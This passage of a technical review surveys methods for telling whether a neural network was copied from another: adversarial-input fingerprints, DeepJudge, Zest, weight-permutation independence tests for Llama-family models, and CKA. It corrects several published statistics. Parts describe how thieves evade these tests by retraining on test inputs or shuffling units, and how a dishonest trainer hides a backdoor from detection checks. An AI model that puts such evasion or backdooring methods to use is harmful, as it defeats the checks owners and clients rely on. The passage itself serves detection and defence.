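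Cao and colleagues also objected to the common practice of scoring such tests by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen copy looks more like the victim than a randomly chosen control does. The AUC reaches its maximum of 1 whenever every copy outranks every control, even if the gap between the two groups is tiny. An owner who has tested only a few models needs a wide gap, because the next independent model may look more like the victim than any of the controls. Cao and colleagues therefore devised a score that also increases with the range of thresholds at which a test identifies the copies without flagging the controls.

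### Comparing each model with itself

ModelDiff, which Li and colleagues published in 2021, also uses adversarial inputs, but it doesn't compare the two models' answers directly. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, describe its central device, the decision distance vector. The examiner takes a set of ordinary inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an adversarial version $u_i$ of each, and records how far each pair moves a model's output:

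$$\mathrm{DDV}(f)=\big(d(f(x_1),f(u_1)),\ \dots,\ d(f(x_n),f(u_n))\big).$$

Suppose the victim's vector for three pairs is (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). A fine-tuned copy's vector might be (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) and an independent model's (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, is 0.995 between the victim and the copy but 0.36 between the victim and the independent model.

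Each entry in a model's vector compares two of that model's own outputs, so the two models don't need to have the same classes. If a thief has retrained a stolen animal classifier to recognise vehicles, a matching rate is meaningless, but the examiner can still compute both vectors.

### DeepJudge's six distances

*Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single measure works for every kind of copying. Its system, DeepJudge, computes up to six distances between the victim and the suspect, compares each with the same distance between the victim and control models, and decides by vote whether the suspect is a copy.

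Two of the distances need only black-box access. Their test inputs start as pictures that the victim classifies with high confidence. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) then changes each picture in ten small steps that increase the victim's error, while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

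Let $f$ be the victim, $g$ the suspect, $T$ the set of altered inputs $x'_i$, and $y_i$ the right answers. A model's robustness is its accuracy on $T$, and the robustness distance is the difference between the two models' robustness:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(f,T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_i \mathbf 1[f(x'_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{RobD}=\big|\mathrm{Rob}(g,T)-\mathrm{Rob}(f,T)\big|.$$

These pictures were chosen in the attack to fool the victim, which gets almost none of them right, so RobD is roughly the suspect's accuracy on them. RobD is near 0 for a close copy, which makes the same errors, and near 1 for an independent network, which usually isn't fooled.

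The second distance, JSD, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' probabilities, averaged over $T$. Chen and colleagues call it a distance, but their formula omits the square root that would make it a metric.

The other four require white-box access. Let $\phi_{l,i}(x)$ be the output of unit $i$ in layer $l$ of the victim and $\psi_{l,i}(x)$ that of the unit in the same position in the suspect. Let $S(z)$ be 1 if $z$ exceeds a set activation level and 0 otherwise. The neuron output distance (NOD) and neuron activation distance (NAD) are

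$$\mathrm{NOD}_{l,i}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}|\phi_{l,i}(x)-\psi_{l,i}(x)|,\qquad \mathrm{NAD}_{l,i}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}|S(\phi_{l,i}(x))-S(\psi_{l,i}(x))|.$$

The layer output distance (LOD) and layer activation distance (LAD) cover a whole layer of $N_l$ units:

$$\mathrm{LOD}_l=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\|\phi_l(x)-\psi_l(x)\|_2,\qquad \mathrm{LAD}_l=\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\mathrm{NAD}_{l,i}.$$

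For example, suppose two models are compared on one input, using a layer of two units and an activation level of 1. If the victim's units output (3, 0) and the suspect's output (6, 0), the NOD values are 3 and 0 and LOD is 3, but NAD and LAD are zero because the same unit is active in both models. If the suspect's units output (0, 4) instead, the NOD values are 3 and 4, LOD is 5, and NAD and LAD are 1. NAD and LAD can't exceed 1 under these formulas, but the published values go above 60, presumably because they are percentages.

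For each unit in its white-box tests, DeepJudge takes an ordinary input and changes it until the unit in the victim model responds more strongly than a threshold based on that unit's maximum response to the training data. Generating these inputs for CIFAR-10 took 20 minutes, compared with about four seconds for the black-box inputs. Shallow layers separated copies from independent models best, because fine-tuning changes those layers least.

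All four internal distances assume that each unit in one model corresponds to the same-numbered unit in the other. This holds for copied and fine-tuned weights, but not if the thief reorders the units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. There is also no reason to expect it to hold for a surrogate trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues used only the two black-box distances on surrogates.

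### Thresholds and votes

The control models had the victim's architecture and training procedure. Chen and colleagues trained 12 on the victim's own half of the training data, with new starting weights, and 12 on the other half. For each metric they computed a lower bound, LB, from the controls' distances with a one-tailed t-test at the 99 per cent level, and multiplied it by a relaxing factor:

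$$\tau=\alpha\cdot \mathrm{LB}.$$

$\alpha$ is 0.9 for the black-box metrics and 0.6 for the white-box ones. A metric counts as a vote for "copy" if the suspect's distance is at or below $\tau$, and the verdict is "copy" if more than half of the available metrics count as such votes. With black-box access, a "copy" verdict requires both votes. With full access it requires four, so the four internal distances can produce a "copy" verdict without a vote from either black-box metric.

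The 99 per cent level gives less protection than it appears to. For robustness distance on CIFAR-10, $\tau$ is 0.816, so LB is 0.816 / 0.9 = 0.907. The two groups of controls averaged 0.920 and 0.926, with standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.030. LB is so close to those averages that it is evidently a bound on the average control's score, not on the score of a single innocent model. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of innocent models would score below 0.907. Most of the protection comes from $\alpha$, which Chen and colleagues chose by experience.

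By their own formula, the false positive rate falls as $\alpha$ decreases, although they write that it rises. A smaller $\alpha$ lowers the threshold, so fewer models score below it and DeepJudge classifies fewer as copies. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the threshold would be 0.635. No control would score near it, but a surrogate scoring 0.715 would go undetected. Raising $\alpha$ to protect innocent developers, as their remark suggests, would lead to more false accusations.

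### What DeepJudge caught and missed

These are the black-box results on CIFAR-10, where the victim was 84.8 per cent accurate:

| Suspect | Accuracy | RobD | JSD | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fine-tuned | 82.1% | 0.000 | 0.002 | Copy |
| All layers fine-tuned | 79.9% | 0.192 | 0.162 | Copy |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 79.4% | 0.237 | 0.197 | Copy |
| 60% of weights pruned, then fine-tuned | 81.1% | 0.318 | 0.233 | Copy |
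| Surrogate, ES Attack | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | Copy |
| Surrogate, Knockoff | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | Copy |
| Surrogate, Jacobian-based | 40.3% | 0.497 | 0.541 | Not a copy |
| Controls, same data | 84.2% | 0.920 | 0.603 | Not a copy |
| Controls, other data | 84.9% | 0.926 | 0.615 | Not a copy |
| *Threshold* | | *0.816* | *0.537* | |

Both metrics separated the fine-tuned and pruned copies from the controls by a wide margin, with an AUC of 1. The four white-box distances also separated them completely. For example, the average NOD was at most 0.62 for the copies and at least 3.09 for the controls, with a threshold of 1.79.

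The three surrogates came from different attacks. Knockoff queries the victim with pictures from another public collection, ES Attack generates its own queries from noise, and the Jacobian-based attack starts from a few real pictures and varies them. DeepJudge missed the Jacobian-based surrogates on all three datasets where Chen and colleagues tried them. These surrogates were 15 to 55 percentage points less accurate than their victims, and Chen and colleagues argue that such poor imitations hardly threaten an owner. That is reasonable for a picture classifier with 40 per cent accuracy, but less so for the digit reader, which was still 83.6 per cent accurate and got no votes.

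Chen and colleagues found that the distances to the victim usually fell as a Knockoff or ES surrogate trained, and they conclude that a better extraction is easier to detect. The pattern reverses across attacks, where the Knockoff surrogate is more accurate than the ES one but much farther from the victim. The same happened with handwritten digits, where the Knockoff surrogate was 94.8 per cent accurate with a robustness distance of 0.491, and the ES surrogate was 88.7 per cent accurate with a distance of 0.175.

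Another problem is that the controls are all about as accurate as the victim. Robustness distance is roughly accuracy on a set of altered pictures, so an inaccurate model gets a low score even if it isn't a copy. The Jacobian-based surrogate scored below the robustness threshold, but an independent classifier with 40 per cent accuracy might well do the same. The Knockoff surrogate's score of 0.715 may partly reflect its ten-point shortfall in ordinary accuracy. The ES surrogate is much stronger evidence of copying, because it labels 67 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly but only about 14 per cent of those designed to fool the victim. Independent controls as accurate as each surrogate would show how much of its score comes from copying.

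Chen and colleagues watermarked a CIFAR-10 model by training it to label pictures of cars as "cat" when they carried an apple logo. Accuracy on this trigger set was 100 per cent for the watermarked model, below 1 per cent for the three surrogates extracted from it, and about 0.05 per cent for independent models. The surrogates had learned the watermarked model's task from queries unrelated to apple logos.

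### How far past the boundary

DeepJudge's results depend heavily on how the examiner alters the pictures. Chen and colleagues repeated the robustness test on CIFAR-10 with other attacks:

| Test inputs | Copy, all layers fine-tuned | Independent model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, smallest change that works | 0.905 | 0.999 | 0.094 |
| PGD, a third of the usual limit | 0.733 | 0.989 | 0.256 |
| PGD, usual limit | 0.192 | 0.920 | 0.728 |
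| PGD, three times the limit | 0.046 | 0.573 | 0.527 |

With the smallest changes, the pictures barely cross the victim's boundary, and fine-tuning shifts the copy's boundary enough that it classifies them correctly again. The CW threshold was 0.897, so DeepJudge would have missed this copy. With the largest changes, many independent models misclassify the pictures too. In IPGuard, $k$ controls the same trade-off. An examiner has to tune the size of the changes on known copies and controls before testing a suspect.

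### Thieves who know the test

Chen and colleagues then tested DeepJudge against thieves who had prepared for it. One thief had the black-box test inputs and fine-tuned the stolen model to label them correctly. Another had the white-box inputs and trained the model to behave differently on them. A third knew only what kind of test to expect and used adversarial training, which trains a model to label altered pictures correctly in general. A fourth retrained the stolen model to read house numbers.

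| Thief's method | Accuracy | RobD | Black-box votes for "copy" | White-box votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the black-box inputs | 81.4% | 0.985 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Trains on the white-box inputs | 71.9% | 0.519 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Retrains for house numbers | 93.3% on the new task | – | – | 4 of 4 |

DeepJudge gave the right verdict every time, but only because the examiner had access to the suspect model's internals. An owner who could only query the suspect would have cleared the first and third thieves. Evading detection this way lowered the accuracy of the first thief's model by only about three points, and the third's by ten.

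The owner can respond by changing the inputs. New test pictures made from different originals exposed the first thief. Against adversarial training, it helped to start from pictures that the victim model classified with low confidence, perhaps because these lie nearer the decision boundary and a small change can still move them across it. The owner should therefore keep the test inputs secret and hold some in reserve. But an owner who gets a negative result and keeps trying other inputs until one comes out positive increases the risk of a false accusation with each attempt.

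### Zest and the parts of a picture that matter

*A Zest of LIME* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the reasons for two models' answers instead of the answers alone. Its method, Zest, uses LIME, a tool that explains a single prediction by finding which parts of the input it depends on.

The examiner first picks a set of reference pictures, by default 128 from the training set, and divides each into patches. LIME hides random combinations of patches, submits the altered pictures to the model, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from the visible patches. A patch's weight in the formula is how much it adds to the score. Suppose a model gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of being a cat, 40 per cent with the ear hidden, 70 per cent with the body hidden and 90 per cent with the background hidden. The weights are then 0.5 for the ear, 0.2 for the body and 0 for the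 background.

The examiner joins the weights from all the reference pictures into one long list, the model's signature, and takes the cosine distance between two signatures $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{s_A\cdot s_B}{\|s_A\|\,\|s_B\|}.$$

If a copy's weights for the cat picture are (0.45, 0.25, 0.05), its distance from the first model is about 0.01. An independent model that recognises cats mainly by their bodies, with weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), has a distance of 0.51, even though it and the copy may both call the picture a cat. The models being compared can have different architectures, because the signature depends only on the patches and the scores.

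A raw distance has no obvious meaning, so the instructions with the Zest code, *Zest-Model-Distance*, recommend dividing it by a reference distance. To test whether a small network is a surrogate of a larger one, the examiner independently trains at least five pairs of networks, one of each architecture, and uses the average distance within the pairs as the reference. According to the instructions, a ratio below 1 is enough to claim that the two models are related.

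That rule makes it much too easy to label independent models as related. The reference distance is an average, so about half of all independent pairs should fall below it. If five independent pairs have distances of 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.17, the average is 0.154, and three of the five would count as related. A ratio below 1 is at most weak evidence, and the examiner needs to know how far below 1 independent pairs usually fall.

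Matching the architectures of the control pairs is still sound advice. *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) measured Zest distances among 13 ready-made CIFAR-10 models. Ten of them belonged to a larger family of architectures, and for nine of those ten, the closest model came from the same family. DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, for example, were 0.14 apart. Models from two developers who pick the same popular design can therefore look related without any copying.

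Zest also needs many queries. By default, it makes 1,000 altered versions of each of 128 reference pictures, which takes 128,000 queries per model. Severi and colleagues found that the models ranked in much the same order with 64 reference pictures, but noticeably differently with 32. The service must also return scores, because LIME cannot be fitted to labels alone.

### A simpler rival

The victim's own mistakes may work as well as these specially constructed inputs. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, propose a baseline that needs no gradients or altered pictures. The owner collects test pictures that the victim gets wrong and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers. They call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way.

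An unaltered copy always repeats the victim's errors. For a different model, Godinot and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often it departs from them. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, the suspect's is $b$, and the two disagree on a share $\delta$ of all inputs, then on inputs the victim gets wrong they disagree at least

$$\frac{\delta-(1-b)}{1-a}$$

of the time. The suspect can disagree with a correct victim only by being wrong itself, which accounts for at most $1-b$ of all inputs, and any further disagreement must fall on the victim's errors. If both models are 90 per cent accurate and disagree on 15 per cent of inputs, a random picture reveals the difference 15 per cent of the time and one of the victim's errors at least half the time. For the retrained Fashion-MNIST networks described earlier, which disagreed on only 6.6 per cent of pictures, the bound is negative and guarantees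 nothing.

Godinot and colleagues tested the baseline as part of a larger comparison. They split every fingerprinting method into three parts, abbreviated QuRD: how it chooses queries, how it represents the answers, and how it decides whether a model is a copy. They rebuilt IPGuard, ModelDiff, Zest and SAC (sample correlation), then recombined the parts into about 100 new methods. SAC records how similar a model's answers are for every pair of inputs and compares the resulting tables between models.

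The following figures are the percentages of copies each method caught with 100 queries, at a threshold where it wrongly accused no more than 5 per cent of unrelated models:

| Method | Fine-tuned | Transferred to other data | Pruned | Surrogate from probabilities | Surrogate from labels | Surrogate from labels, "adversarial" variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test inputs | 100 | 48 | 71 | 46 | 7 | 6 |
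| IPGuard | 100 | 100 | 94 | 64 | 12 | 2 |
| ModelDiff | 100 | 100 | 94 | 59 | 14 | 16 |
| Zest | 100 | 78 | 86 | 74 | 38 | 29 |
| SAC | 100 | 100 | 92 | 81 | 59 | 100 |
| Victim's errors | 100 | 100 | 91 | 78 | 46 | 92 |

Inputs near the boundary clearly improve on random ones for copied weights, but they help little against surrogates trained on labels. The two methods that use the victim's mistakes do far better against those surrogates. By Godinot and colleagues' own figures, SAC outperforms their baseline on every kind of surrogate, although they write that the baseline equals or beats all the earlier methods. The baseline comes close to SAC and is much simpler, but it needs correctly labelled pictures and a victim that makes mistakes. Zest had only 100 queries here, less than a thousandth of its default, so its row shows how it performs with few queries.

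IPGuard's success with fine-tuned and pruned copies conflicts with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that its matching rate fell drastically for every such copy except those with only the last layer fine-tuned. Their fine-tuning may have been harsher, and they used a single value of $k$. The threshold may also matter, because independent models in their tests matched on only 2 to 3 per cent of IPGuard's points, so a copy could lose most of its matches and still be distinguishable from them.

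Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400 queries. Using fewer queries also makes the suspect's operator less likely to notice the test. The methods can also be combined. Starting IPGuard's search from pictures that the victim gets wrong raised its detection rate by about ten percentage points on one benchmark.

Godinot and colleagues are just as critical of the benchmarks, the collections of related and unrelated models on which researchers test these methods. Nearly every method catches exact and fine-tuned copies, so an average over all tasks hides how the methods differ on surrogates, where the differences are largest. SAC's developers also built one of the benchmarks, SACBench. In it, how often two models disagree on the victim's errors, the kind of input SAC uses, neatly separates related pairs from unrelated ones. On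 the other benchmark, ModelReuse, the two groups overlap heavily. A high score on SACBench may therefore reflect how its developers made the models more than how well the method would work against a real thief.

### When independent models ought to look alike

One can also use model distances to test whether a company trained a model as its client asked. A dishonest company might add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a chosen answer to certain inputs. In this test, an unusually large distance from honestly trained models is suspicious.

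In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have a client send the same short stretch of training to servers at several companies and compare the resulting models with Zest. Honest servers start from the same weights and differ only through chance, so their models should form a tight cluster. The client finds that cluster and uses a statistical test to decide whether each server's model belongs to it. In 15 experiments, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers, the method caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, an accuracy of 99.6 per cent. The abstract gives this figure as the share of malicious servers detected, which was 100 per cent in the detailed results.

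Distances between weights did worse in these experiments, because a dishonest server could hide its backdoor by training with smaller steps. Plain output distances worked but looked easier to fool. Attackers who tried to imitate an honest model on Zest's hidden-patch pictures did not get inside the cluster, even when they knew the reference pictures. The models in this study all shared a recent ancestor, so the accuracy measured here doesn't carry over to a suspect trained from scratch. Zest also works only for classifiers.

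Berta and colleagues consider a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer, orders a model with a known recipe, and checks it for a backdoor. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of its own, measures the ordered model's median distance from the clean ones, and picks the threshold that best separates the two groups it trained. They compared five sets of inputs, five ways to measure the difference on one input, and four ways to combine the results. The most reliable measure was the standard deviation, over the inputs, of the cosine distance between the two models' raw scores.

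They scored each choice by Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. These are the results for normally trained models on two sets of everyday pictures and one of faces:

| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial pictures | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
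| Training pictures | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pictures generated to reveal a backdoor | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.43 |

With 28 models per column, one misjudged model changes the score by 0.07, so the smaller differences mean little. ModelDiff scored 0.79 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.29 on Imagenette.

Ordinary test pictures work well for the authority's measure, although they are a poor way to recognise a stolen model. The clean models differ only in their random starts, and the authority wants to ignore those differences. Boundary inputs magnify them, so Berta and colleagues rule out IPGuard, which relies on such inputs. Comparing raw scores also reveals differences between models that give the same labels.

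The ranking changed when the company knew the method and trained its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. On a set of models that included some trained this way, ordinary test pictures scored 0.48, while pictures generated to reveal a backdoor scored 0.72.

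## Comparing weights and internal activations

An examiner with white-box access can compare two models' weights directly instead of inferring a relationship from their answers. This gives much stronger evidence if the suspect contains copied weights, but usually none if its maker trained it from scratch on the victim's answers.

### Distances between weights

The simplest measures take the weights of one layer from each model, written as two long lists $W_A$ and $W_B$:

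$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\|W_A-W_B\|_2}{\|W_A\|_2},\qquad \cos(W_A,W_B)=\frac{W_A\cdot W_B}{\|W_A\|_2\,\|W_B\|_2}.$$

The relative distance is the Euclidean distance divided by the norm of the victim's weights, because the same change matters more in a layer whose weights are small. If fine-tuning moves the weights (3, 4) to (3.3, 3.6), the Euclidean distance is 0.5, the relative distance is 0.10 and the cosine is 0.995. If all the weights double, the relative distance is 1 but the cosine is still 1, since the cosine doesn't depend on the norm. Two unrelated layers with equal norms and millions of weights each usually have a cosine near 0 and a relative distance near 1.41, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

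These measures are meaningful only if weights in the same position serve the same function in both models. In practice, the models must have the same architecture, the same order of units and a shared starting point. Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, note that a matrix with the same name has 1,024 by 4,096 entries in a Llama model and 1,024 by 2,304 in a Gemma model, and that some model families merge several matrices into one. They therefore compare statistics of each model's gradients under random noise, a method that sorted 58 models into five families with 94 per cent accuracy.

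When all three conditions hold, weight distance also shows how much later training changed a model. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B with two of its descendants. For each of the first eight layers, it measured the most that the change in the query matrix, a part of the attention mechanism, could stretch any input. The result was 0.4 to 0.6 for the chat version and 6 to 12 for Code Llama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens (word fragments).

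The cosine falls with further training too, but published figures for the same models disagree widely. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed it for several descendants of Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues reprinted earlier values for the same models:

| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training, tokens | Cosine, Tang and colleagues | Cosine, reprinted by Zhang and colleagues |
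|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.013 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.011 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.010 |

WizardMath appears nearly identical to its parent in one column and unrelated to it in another, probably because the teams lined up the weights differently. Tang and colleagues matched corresponding parameters before comparing them. If an examiner instead joins all the weights into a single list, adding one token to the vocabulary lengthens the first matrix and shifts every later weight out of alignment. An examiner who finds a near-zero cosine should therefore check the matrix shapes before concluding that two models are unrelated.

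### Changes that move the weights but not the outputs

A thief can also deliberately change the copy's weights so that they no longer line up with the original's. Without changing a language model's outputs, the thief can reorder and rescale its units, as described earlier, and apply rotations and other linear maps in its attention layers.

An attention layer turns each token's activations into a query and a key, and uses the dot product of one token's query with another's key to decide how much attention to pay. Multiplying the query matrix $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $C$, and the key matrix $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $C$, leaves every dot product unchanged:

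$$(xW_QC)(yW_KC^{-\top})^\top=xW_QW_K^\top y^\top.$$

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Doubling the query's first number and halving its second gives (2, 1), and doing the opposite to the key gives (1.5, 2). Their dot product is still 5. If $C$ is a rotation, both vectors rotate together. Llama and many other models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so in those models only some choices of $C$ leave the outputs unchanged.

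These changes take almost no effort and can make a direct comparison useless. When Tang and colleagues reordered the units of Llama 3.1 8B in every way its structure allows, the cosine similarity between the original and the reordered copy fell from 1 to 0.043, about the value they found for unrelated models.

An examiner can either align the units first or compare quantities that these changes don't affect. To align two layers, the examiner computes the similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Alignment reduces the distance between the two-unit network and its swapped copy from 10 to 0. It also makes unrelated models look more alike than they are, because it finds the best available pairing between them too, so the examiner has to align the control models in the same way. DeepJudge computes its internal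 distances without aligning units.

### A test for independent starting weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test from the same idea. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models were trained from separately drawn random weights. The test treats only those starting weights as random and takes the data, its order and all other choices as fixed parts of the training procedure.

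Two models trained on identical data from different random starts are therefore independent under this definition. A student model distilled from a teacher's outputs is also independent of the teacher if it had its own random start. A surrogate built from queries is independent too, although it derives from the victim, so a test that finds no dependence can't rule out model extraction.

The basic version is a permutation test. The examiner makes $T$ copies of one model, each with its units in a new random order, and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, comes from the rank of the unshuffled model:

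$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar}}{T+1}.$$

If two models share a starting point, their units are still in corresponding positions, so every shuffle makes them less similar. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

The p-values are exact because ordinary training does not favour any order of the units. The random starting weights are equally likely in any order, and reordering them before training with a standard method such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam produces the same final model with its units reordered. A shuffled copy is therefore just as likely to result from the training run as the real model. If the other model is independent, the real model's similarity to it is equally likely to have any rank among the $T+1$ values (Zhu and colleagues break ties at random). A p-value of 0.01 or lower then occurs in 1 per cent of independent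 pairs, whatever the training data or similarity measure.

Only the model being shuffled has to meet these conditions, so an owner who knows how they trained their own model can run the test without trusting the suspect's developer. A training method that gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position would violate the conditions. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, needs a slightly more general proof.

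A very small p-value would require an enormous number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. It takes one layer from each model and pairs up the units by the cosine similarity of their weights or activations. If unit $i$ in the first model is paired with unit $\pi(i)$ in the second, the Spearman correlation between the two orders is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

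where $h$ is the number of units. If five units are paired in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the sum is 2 and $r$ is 0.9. For independent models, all pairings are equally likely and $r$ is usually near 0. The same symmetry therefore gives the distribution of $r$ in advance, and no shuffling is needed. The test converts $r$ to a p-value with

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and a t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom, which is a very close approximation for wide layers. In a layer of 11,008 units, the width in the 7-billion-parameter Llama models, a correlation of only 0.05 would give a p-value of less than one in ten million.

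The units in each block of a transformer can be reordered separately, so the blocks give independent p-values. Fisher's method combines them by adding their logarithms.

### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The tests detected all 69 pairs that shared an ancestor. For each of these pairs, the permutation test gave its minimum p-value of 0.01, and the two faster tests, one on weights and one on activations, gave p-values below $10^{-307}$. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

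One of the related models was Llemma, a descendant of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training. Its p-value was still below $10^{-307}$. Tang and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.5 between the two models, but in a model this large even a weak resemblance between corresponding units can't plausibly be chance.

The models' outputs were much less informative. By the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, Code Llama was farther from its parent, Llama 2, than the independently trained Amber and the original Llama were. Earlier researchers had found raw Euclidean weight distance unreliable because it also placed some related pairs farther apart than unrelated ones. The permutation test uses this distance successfully because it compares each pair with shuffled versions of itself, which cancels out differences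 in the overall size of the weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, and found that it was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. By contrast, the p-value for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B was 0.57. They also trained two models with the same architecture and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no statistically significant evidence that these two models were related at any of four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens.

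A low p-value doesn't show which model came first. Two models may be parent and child, or they may both descend from a third.

### When the thief shuffles the units

A thief can defeat these tests by shuffling the stolen model's units. The p-values remain valid, but the copy no longer gets a low one. Zhu and colleagues' robust version counters the shuffling by pairing up the units twice.

In most recent language models, each feed-forward hidden unit multiplies a "gate" value by an "up" value, each computed with its own weights. Anyone shuffling the units must reorder both sets of weights the same way, or the model will multiply the wrong values together. The examiner pairs the two models' units once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two pairings. If the suspect is a shuffled copy, both pairings recover the same shuffle.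 If it is independent, the pairings should agree only by chance.

This version no longer guarantees exact p-values. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no change that preserves the model's outputs can reorder one set of weights without the other. In practice the results behaved like p-values. They were close to evenly spread for the 141 independent pairs and below $10^{-307}$ for all the related ones.

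The robust test also worked after a much harsher change. In Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2, Zhu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers one at a time with randomly initialized layers trained to reproduce the old layers' outputs. The result was below $10^{-170}$ for 31 of the 32 layers. It was still about $10^{-26}$ for the other layer, whose replacement reproduced the original outputs poorly.

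Each replacement layer had its own random initialization and was trained only on the old layer's outputs, which amounts to distilling a single layer. The replacement should count as independent under the original null hypothesis. The robust test can therefore detect a copied function as well as copied weights, at least when the copy is trained to imitate the original layer by layer. This doesn't show that the test would detect an ordinary surrogate, whose maker sees only the original model's final answers.

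The results include one whole model made by distillation, DistilGPT2, which the robust test linked to GPT-2 with a value of about $10^{-63}$. This result fits the definition of independence if DistilGPT2 started from some of GPT-2's weights, a common way to begin distillation.

Because the test works layer by layer, it can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified the layers it had kept. In the first feed-forward layer, Meta had apparently kept 8,192 of the 14,336 units, chosen from throughout the layer. Tests on individual matrices also revealed mixed origins in StripedHyena, which reuses parts of Mistral 7B. In its first block, the query matrix matched Mistral's with a p-value of about $10^{-189}$, but the gate and up matrices had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72.

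### Comparing activations with CKA

Another way to avoid matching units is to compare how each model relates its inputs to one another. Suppose a model gives three inputs the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a second model gives them the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, which are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The individual numbers differ, but the dot product of the activations for any two inputs is the same in both models.

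Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares these dot products. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row for each of $n$ inputs. The tables of dot products are $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}},\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top.$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $H$ subtracts each unit's average activation. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if someone reorders, rotates or uniformly rescales the activations. It also works when the two models have different numbers of units.

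The score is badly inflated when there are many more units than inputs. Tang and colleagues generated two sets of unrelated random activations, with 200 inputs and 8,192 units, and got a CKA of 0.976. In so many dimensions, random inputs are almost perpendicular, so both tables contain large numbers on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. The tables look alike only because each input resembles itself. The correction sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces each trace in the formula with

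$$\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{s(\tilde K)\,s(\tilde L)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,s(\tilde K\tilde L)}{n-2},$$

where $s$ is the sum of all the entries in a table. The traces in the denominator use $\tilde K$ twice or $\tilde L$ twice. With this correction, the score for the random activations fell to 0.001.

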